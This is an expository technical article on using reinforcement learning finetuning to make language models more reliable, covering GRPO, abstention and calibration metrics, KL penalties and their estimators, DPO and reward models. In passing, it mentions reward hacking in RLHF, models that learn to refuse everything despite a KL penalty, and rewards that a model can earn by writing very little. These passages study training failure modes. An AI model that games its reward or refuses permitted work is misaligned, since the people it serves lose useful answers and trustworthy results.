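# Reinforcement learning finetuning for more reliable language models

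## What reliability means and how reinforcement learning changes a language model

Reinforcement learning finetuning is a late stage in building a language model. The model writes responses, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers first used this method to make chatbots helpful and pleasant, and later to raise their scores in mathematics and programming. Some researchers now use it to make models more reliable, so that they give fewer false statements, answer "I don't know" when another answer would probably be wrong, and state a level of confidence that matches how often they are right. The difficulty is making a model more reliable without damaging its other abilities.

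### From predicting text to scoring answers

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's parameters on a huge body of text until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base completed the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

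Supervised finetuning usually comes next. People or other models write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those exact responses token by token. This imitation teaches the question-and-answer format efficiently, but the data contains no examples of what to avoid.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses it is trained on, and each score applies to a whole response. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training on the model's own responses matters most for reliability, because a fixed set of good answers doesn't show which questions this particular model gets wrong. Supervised methods can partly work around this by sampling from the model first. For one supervised baseline, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 responses to every training question and relabelled a question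 "I don't know" if none was correct. Those labels describe the model at the time of sampling and become outdated as training changes it, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling new responses during training.

### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run that started from a pretrained model and skipped supervised finetuning. At each step, the policy (the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) produced 16 rollouts, or sampled responses, for each of 32 questions, for a total of 512. A program then gave each rollout a reward, a number based on whether the final answer matched the known one or the code passed its tests, and on whether the response used the required format. After 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

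Between the rewards and the update sits a comparison. Older practice trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses the other rollouts for the same prompt as the yardstick. With $G$ rollouts and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the group advantage of rollout $i$ is

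$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. The update makes the four correct rollouts more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable.

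How it does this follows from a short piece of calculus. The goal is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. Nobody can sum over every possible response. But since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of this sum is itself an average over responses drawn from the policy, and a handful of samples can estimate it. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. With the advantage in place of the raw reward, the policy gradient is

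$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[A(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The gradient of a token's log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The advantage determines how far the update moves the parameters in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. GRPO's baseline, the group mean, includes the rollout's own reward, but Lambert shows that this only rescales the result by a constant. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift the policy and subtracts a KL penalty to discourage drift from a frozen copy of the starting model.

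Dividing by the standard deviation gives questions that the policy nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, more influence on the parameter update. If only 1 rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 for a correct rollout in an evenly split group. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. Lambert notes that this gives less weight to the rare correct answer to a hard question, which may be the one worth learning from.

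If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula also has no term for truth. Training makes higher-reward answers more probable, so a developer who wants reliability must first express it as a numerical reward.

### Measuring errors and abstentions

A reliable question-answering model makes few errors, abstains when its answer would probably be wrong, and is well calibrated. All three properties can be measured, but accuracy captures only part of reliability.

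| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy (right, of all questions) | 60% | 55% |
| Error rate (wrong, of all questions) | 40% | 10% |
| Coverage (share answered) | 100% | 65% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 60% | 85% |

A is more accurate, but anyone who has to act on the answers would probably prefer B, which is the better choice whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than a sixth of the benefit from a right one. Real models show the same pattern. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways and tested it on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, without letting it look anything up. When only correct answers were rewarded, the model got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong. When abstaining earned a higher reward than a wrong answer, it got 38.7% right and 16.3% wrong. Of the questions it answered,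 the model got about 43% right with the first reward and 70% with the second.

The error rate alone is easy to lower, though. If A withheld 35 answers at random, it would keep about 39 right and 26 wrong, and its error rate would fall from 40% to 26%. A score over all questions also has to assign a value to abstaining. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy over all questions treats an abstention like a wrong answer, the error rate treats it like a right one, and right minus wrong puts it halfway between. Accuracy among answered questions assigns no value to abstaining, but it ignores how many questions went unanswered, so a model could score 99% by answering almost nothing.

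B might even be A with a filter, since removing 35 of A's answers, 30 of them wrong, would give exactly B's results. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at matched coverage. They rank one model's answers by a confidence score, keep as many of the highest-ranked answers as the abstaining model gave, and check which set contains fewer errors. This test is fair, and stricter than those in most training studies.

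Training may also remove knowledge along with the errors. Forced accuracy tests for this by making the model answer every question. Suppose B is model A after training. If B gets 5 of its 35 withheld questions right when forced to answer, its forced accuracy is 60%, the same as before training. By this measure it has lost nothing, and abstaining prevented 30 errors but also withheld 5 correct answers. If B gets none of the 35 right, its forced accuracy falls to 55%, and training has done some harm.

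*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar test, using models trained with different penalties for wrong answers. On the questions that one penalised model declined to answer, a model trained with no penalty was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% on the full set. So the penalised model mostly abstained where it should have. The tradeoff was worse with a much heavier penalty, ten times the reward for a correct answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model trained with that penalty declined to answer about a third of the questions, and the unpenalised model got 75.2% of those right.

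Current commercial models also abstain needlessly. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, some of which had no valid option. ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy and abstained most often, on 68.6% of all questions and 63.0% of those with a valid option. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 1.1%.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it turns out to be right. Of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each:

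$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\bar y_b-\bar c_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar y_b$ and $\bar c_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in bin $b$. The best possible value is zero.

If model A answered 60% of questions correctly and attached "60% sure" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a reader couldn't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Model A's discrimination would be no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. Model A's Brier score would be 0.24.

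### Which source an answer contradicts

All these measures assume that someone can tell a wrong answer from a right one, which depends on what the answer should agree with. A hallucination can contradict the text supplied to the model or the facts about the world, and an answer can easily do one without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that contains the false statement that Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 is factually correct but contradicts the prompt, so its answer would be right in a quiz but an error in a summary.

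Papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces the terms to tasks with a single source text, where an intrinsic hallucination contradicted the source and an extrinsic one could not be verified from it. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, keeps "intrinsic" for conflict with the input but redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the model's training data. Under that definition, an answer that was true when the training data were collected but has since become false is an error, though not a hallucination.

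Reinforcement learning studies of short factual questions mostly grade the model's answers by comparing them with a reference answer. Wei and colleagues use another language model to make this comparison and count every incorrect answer as a hallucination. This method is practical, but when the model works from retrieved documents, an answer that matches the reference earns full reward even if it contradicts those documents.

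### Reliability across repeated runs

Reliability is defined more broadly for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew their definition from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Its four dimensions are consistency over repeated runs, robustness to rephrased instructions and faulty tools, predictability (which includes calibration and discrimination), and safety. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm that does.

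Consistency is the one aspect of reliability that question-answering scores don't measure at all. For each task, the researchers estimate the success rate $\hat p$ over several runs and compute $(2\hat p-1)^2$, then average over tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves each task 60% of the time scores 0.04. Both have the same average success rate, but only the first agent's owner can identify the tasks it fails and avoid assigning them to it.

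Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of research-style assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved in customer service but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Consistency stayed low throughout, even with sampling randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These results come from only two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, and the customer-service benchmark had only 26 tasks after faulty ones were removed. The researchers accept that a model capable enough to always be right would also be consistent, but argue that below that level, two models with equal accuracy can fail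 in very different ways.

Reinforcement learning studies of reliability rarely measure most of this. They typically report accuracy, error rate and some combination of the two, and the calibration studies add a calibration score. They usually don't report whether the model gives the same answer when asked again or when the question is reworded, or how much damage its remaining errors would do. The training objective is part of the reason. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that both supervised and reinforcement learning objectives score each response to each input on its own, so a contradiction between the answers to two related questions is not penalized. GRPO does compare responses, but only through their rewards and only within one prompt. It may make answers more consistent as a by-product, by pushing a question that the model gets right 10 times in 16 towards 16, but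 researchers would still need to measure consistency to find out.

Some methods need no answer key. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes methods that reward agreement among the final answers of repeated samples. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time receives the maximum reward. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies a related idea to paraphrases of one question.

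Accuracy can also rise while consistency falls. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025), standard GRPO raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images and video, but the model's written reasoning agreed less often with its final answer. A modified reward, which also checked whether the model chose the same answer after the options were shuffled, restored the agreement and raised accuracy over standard GRPO by 2.2 points on the video benchmarks and 1.5 points on the math benchmarks.

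## The KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point

The policy gradient moves probability towards whatever earns the most reward, and nothing in it preserves what the model learned in pretraining. If one response to a prompt has the highest reward, the policy with the highest expected reward gives that response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. In earlier experiments on translation, summarisation and dialogue, the collapse appeared as repetitive and less fluent text. It also matters for reliability, because a model that always gives the same answer no longer shows its uncertainty by varying its answers.

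The usual remedy is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017 to finetune models that generate sequences, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it in 2019 to language models trained on human preferences. It then became standard in training on human feedback, though several teams that train reasoning models now leave it out.

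### The objective and its optimum

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

To compute it, take a response from the policy, divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's responses. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises the expected reward minus the penalty:

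$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with probability 0.3, gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 and says "I don't know" with probability 0.1. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, anything else gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. An unchanged model has no penalty and scores 0.30. A model that is always correct has a KL divergence of log(1/0.3), about 1.20, so it scores 1 − 0.5 × 1.20 = 0.40. The policy with the highest score lies between these two.

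Finding it takes only a little algebra. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all responses, and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

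The objective then becomes $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Its probability for each response is the original probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example, $\pi^*$ answers correctly with probability 0.76, and the objective equals 0.54.

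Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the weight of the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. At β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, and a smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. In this reading, training can fail because the reward and β may define a bad target, or because training may fail to reach a good one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reading gives little help in choosing β, so researchers still have to find the best value for factual accuracy by experiment.

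### One question under three rewards

Changing the rewards considerably changes the optimum, even with the same question and β = 0.5. The table lists rewards in the order correct, wrong, "I don't know". The probabilities in the last row do not sum to 1 because of rounding.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Optimum for rewards (1, 0, 0) | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
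| Optimum for rewards (1, 0, 1) | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Optimum for rewards (1, −1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Rewarding only the correct answer cuts errors by about two thirds, but it cuts abstention by the same factor. The wrong answer remains six times as likely as "I don't know", because the two receive the same reward.

When "I don't know" gets the same reward as a correct answer, both roughly double in probability, and the ratio between them stays at 3 to 1. The ratio is preserved under any two-valued reward because all responses with the same reward are scaled by the same factor. Training shifts probability from the low-reward group to the high-reward group but leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. This is true however small β is, so as β approaches zero, the wrong answer disappears and the policy approaches 75% correct and 25% "I don't know". If the reference model's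 probability of a correct answer were 0.05 instead of 0.3, with "I don't know" still at 0.1, the limit would be one third correct and two thirds abstaining. This reward therefore produces more abstention on questions the reference model seldom answered correctly, even though nobody has specified a confidence threshold.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026) builds a training method on this property. Its reward is 1 if a response contains no contradiction with retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, which in theory makes responses with errors rarer without changing the distribution of error-free responses. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), treats the same property as a defect. If the reference model produces one correct solution far more often than another, equal rewards preserve the imbalance however small β is.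 GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward for good responses that the reference model rarely gives. This makes sense for designing molecules, where the user wants many different solutions. If a model already writes well and only needs to stop making false statements, the reference model's proportions among correct responses are mostly worth keeping.

The reward in the last row of the table subtracts a point for a wrong answer. The probability of an error falls from 0.60 to 0.03, which is lower than the probability of abstaining. Abstentions also become less likely, because the correct answer gains so much probability. On a harder question, where the reference model is right with probability 0.01 and wrong with probability 0.89, the same reward raises the probability of "I don't know" from 0.10 to 0.34.

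These figures describe the optimum for one training question whose answers the grader can mark correctly. The model uses the same parameters for every question, and the formula doesn't describe how it will answer questions outside the training set.

### Why β alone does not determine the result

A β of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple but is far above normal practice. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts typical values between 0.001 and 0.05. At 0.05, with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the correct answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the model would miss that answer about five times in a billion. At 0.001 the factor is $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. No real model comes near such an error rate. Results at these settings therefore depend heavily on when training stopped, and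 can't be interpreted as the balance between reward and penalty that β defines in theory.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, turns the formula round to find the β that gives a desired share of correct responses. If the reference model is correct with probability $p$ and the target is $\mu$, then

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

For a target success rate of 90%, β should be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Reaching 99.9% on the question in the example would require β = 0.13. Using a single β for a whole dataset therefore sets different target success rates for questions on which the reference model's accuracy differs.

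The optimum depends only on the ratio of the reward scale to β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation but leaves the KL term unchanged, so relative to the raw rewards, the KL coefficient is effectively β times that standard deviation. This is 0.43β when 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and 0.24β when only 1 is, so the penalty is relatively weaker on very hard and very easy questions.

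Some developers also periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, each round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so $k$ rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by $k$. Two rounds at β = 0.5 would take the example question from 0.76 correct to 0.96. In the experiments, however, resetting the reference model gave a much higher true reward than lowering β. The formula cannot explain this difference, so the path training takes evidently matters as well as the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a similar point about the penalty as a whole, which in practice often changes little compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit.

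A small β can also do harm if the network cannot represent the optimum. Dymetman worked through a full calculation for sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched, so nine were correct. The policy conditioned only on the previous token, so it could not reproduce the reference model's distribution over those nine. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. It was nearly always correct but had lost almost all its variety, despite the penalty. Language models are far more flexible than this toy policy, and Dymetman offers the result as a qualitative prediction, without proving that they will collapse the same way.

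### The two directions of KL

Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives a different number. Suppose the policy produces gibberish half the time, and the reference model would produce it once in a billion responses. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is about 9.7, because it averages over the policy's responses, and the reference model would almost never write half of those. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\pi)$ is 0.69, because it averages over the reference model's responses, which the policy still produces half as often as the reference model does.

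Dropping a response has the opposite effect. A policy that always answers the example question correctly has a divergence of 1.20 in the usual direction and an infinite one in the other, because the reference model gives two answers that the policy never gives. The usual penalty therefore strongly discourages new kinds of text but only penalizes dropping old ones by a limited amount. The penalty for total refusal is also limited, which partly explains why the KL penalty can fail to stop a model from refusing everything, as Che and colleagues prove it can.

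Most papers call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ the reverse KL and the other the forward KL, but a few use the names the other way round, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the optimum for a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\pi)$:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{swap}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda-r(x,y)}$$

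The number λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the example question with rewards (1, 0, 0) and β = 0.5, the swapped penalty gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, close to the 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03 from the usual penalty. At β = 0.001, the swapped penalty leaves the wrong answer with a probability of about 0.0006, while the usual penalty leaves it with practically zero.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that when a KL penalty is combined with a reward, both directions of the KL preserve the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded responses, and both can put most of the probability in one region if the penalty is weak. The textbook intuition, that minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ makes a model concentrate on a few likely outputs and minimising the other direction makes it cover them all, does not carry over to this setting.

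### Clipping limits a different kind of change

The KL penalty is easy to confuse with the clipping in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho_t$ between the current policy's probability and that of the policy that produced the rollouts, and it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

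where $A_t$ is the advantage and ε is usually 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, it stops contributing to the gradient, so further updates on that batch have no reason to raise it more. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a reasoning model, observes that this hardly limits a token that starts at 90% but holds one that starts at 1% to 1.2%. Its method therefore raises the upper limit to 28%.

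Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so it doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many batches. If a token's probability grew by a factor of 1.2 in each of 25 batches, it would rise from 1% to about 95%. The KL penalty compares the policy with the same frozen model throughout training, unless someone resets that model. But it measures divergence only on the training prompts, and whether a small value there preserves the model's other abilities has to be tested.

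### The penalty in the reward or in the loss

Like the expected reward, the KL divergence can only be estimated, from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. Let $\rho$ now be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Two common estimates are

$$k_1=-\log\rho\qquad\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, used the estimator $k_1$, and DeepSeekMath used $k_3$. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 each under the policy and 0.25 and 0.75 under the reference model. $k_1$ is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while $k_3$ is 0.19 and 0.09. Both estimators average 0.14, the true divergence. Many developers prefer $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

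The KL estimate can go in either the reward or the loss, and the choice changes which penalty the model receives. PPO for human feedback traditionally subtracts β times $k_1$ from the reward, and the policy gradient then treats the result like any other reward. GRPO instead adds β times $k_3$ to the loss, which is the function that the software differentiates and minimises.

The policy affects the KL divergence through both the value of the estimate at each sampled token and how often each token is sampled. Differentiating an estimate in the loss accounts for the value but ignores the sampling. For $k_1$, Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient is zero on average, so the penalty adds noise to training without pulling the policy back. For $k_3$, the average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\pi)$, the divergence in the other direction. They call this effect incidental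 and regard such implementations as a bug. Even a correct gradient for each token would be incomplete, since it ignores how an early token changes the divergence at later tokens.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate | Place | Average gradient | Training |
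|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | reward | correct, for the whole response | stable |
| $k_1$ | loss | zero | unstable in many runs |
| $k_3$ | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ | loss | the other KL direction, token by token | stable |

Using $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than the other stable option. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but only Qwen gained more on the untrained subjects than on mathematics.

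Tang and Munos found a smaller practical difference. They trained an 8B Llama model on similar problems at β = 0.001, and using $k_3$ in the loss reached about the same training reward for a given divergence as the correct gradient. They attribute this to the two gradients pointing in nearly the same direction while the policy is still close to the reference model. When they trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one, the policy started far from the reference, and using $k_3$ in the loss made little progress while the correct gradient kept reducing the divergence. The two studies are compatible because Tang and Munos compared rewards during training, while Shah and colleagues compared scores on separate tests. Values of β are still comparable between papers only if the implementations match, because the same β can produce different penalties, or none.

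GRPO's version has another error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that the rollouts often come from a slightly older policy, and that the KL term lacks the weight needed to correct for this. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model trained with the correction, which multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older policy's. Differentiating that ratio also restores the missing part of the gradient. The improvement is largest for tokens that the policy has made very unlikely. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, the uncorrected gradient has a weight of 500 on that token.

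Other work reduces the noise in the KL estimate. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, derived an estimator with lower variance and found that using the corresponding gradient made training more stable in experiments on controlling the sentiment of text. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) computes the divergence exactly for some of the possible next tokens, typically the most likely ones, and samples the rest. This keeps both the value and the gradient correct on average but uses modestly more memory.

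### Reasoning training without the penalty

Many reasoning models avoid these problems by training without a KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that training on human feedback aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, whereas a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far, so the restriction is unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models on very long outputs, also omits the penalty.

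DAPO, which drops the KL penalty, raised a 32B model's score on the AIME 2024 competition to 50%, against 30% for plain GRPO. Training can therefore succeed without the penalty, but we can't tell whether removing it helped, because the report attributes the gain to five other changes and includes no run that isolates this one. Shah and colleagues provide more direct evidence for weakening the penalty, since smaller values of its coefficient β gave higher mathematics scores in their runs. But when they trained asynchronously, with rollouts from a policy several updates old, a correctly placed penalty of 0.005 kept training stable in cases where it was otherwise unstable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept a KL term, updated the reference model periodically and beat DAPO by up to 6 points on AIME, but they also changed the clipping.

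The case for dropping the penalty also depends on the reward. With β = 0 and a reward of 0 or 1, the objective gives the same value to every policy that is always correct, whether it has kept the original model's variety or repeats one memorised solution. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on verifiable rewards often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and makes the model lose skills it had before. Dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward is unreliable. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards based on the model's own certainty, with no answer key. These rewards tend to make training collapse, and a β of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse compared with no penalty.

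DAPO rewarded correct final answers in mathematics, where it is hard to score well without solving the problem. Rewards for factual accuracy or abstaining cover only part of what makes an answer useful, and a model can earn them by writing very little. DAPO's argument therefore applies poorly to reliability training, where part of the aim is to stay close to a helpful starting model.

### Direct preference optimisation

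The closed-form optimum also leads to a method that needs no reinforcement learning loop. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of responses in which a person or a model has marked one as better. Solving the formula for the optimum for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

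Any policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, and its probabilities reveal that reward up to a constant for each prompt. The constant involves the sum $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. But the standard model of preferences assumes that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference matters, so the constant cancels, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out. Putting the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that contains only known quantities:

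$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In the example question with rewards (1, 0, 0), the probability of the correct answer rose from 0.30 to 0.76, and 0.5 × log(0.76/0.30) is about 0.46. The probability of the wrong answer fell from 0.60 to 0.21, which gives about −0.54. The difference is 1, which matches the gap between the two rewards.

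*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats PPO and DPO as two ways to optimize the same objective. PPO approaches the optimum by sampling and scoring responses, while DPO uses the formula for the optimum to turn the problem into supervised learning. DPO takes less compute because it needs neither a separate reward model nor rollouts. Like supervised finetuning, however, it relies on a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, that may not contain the errors made by the model being trained.

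## Reward models learned from human preferences

PPO and GRPO need a reward for every rollout, and people can't score rollouts as fast as training produces them. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 rollouts. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of human judgements, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and use its output as the reward. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It made chatbots much more helpful, but its effect on reliability is mixed because people can't always tell whether the answers they judge are true.

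### Fitting scores to comparisons

A reward model starts out as a language model, usually one that has been through supervised finetuning. A new final layer outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, in place of the next-token probabilities. Raters read a prompt with two or more responses and mark the better one. To link the numbers to the choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons and the same model of preferences that DPO assumes. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choices raters actually made. For a rater who preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

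$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives one response a score of 1.5 and another a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is σ(1), or 73%. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is 0.31 and the update pushes the scores further apart. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes the scores together 2.7 times as hard. These updates cancel out on average when raters choose the first response 73% of the time, so the learned gap between the two scores is the log-odds that raters prefer the first response.

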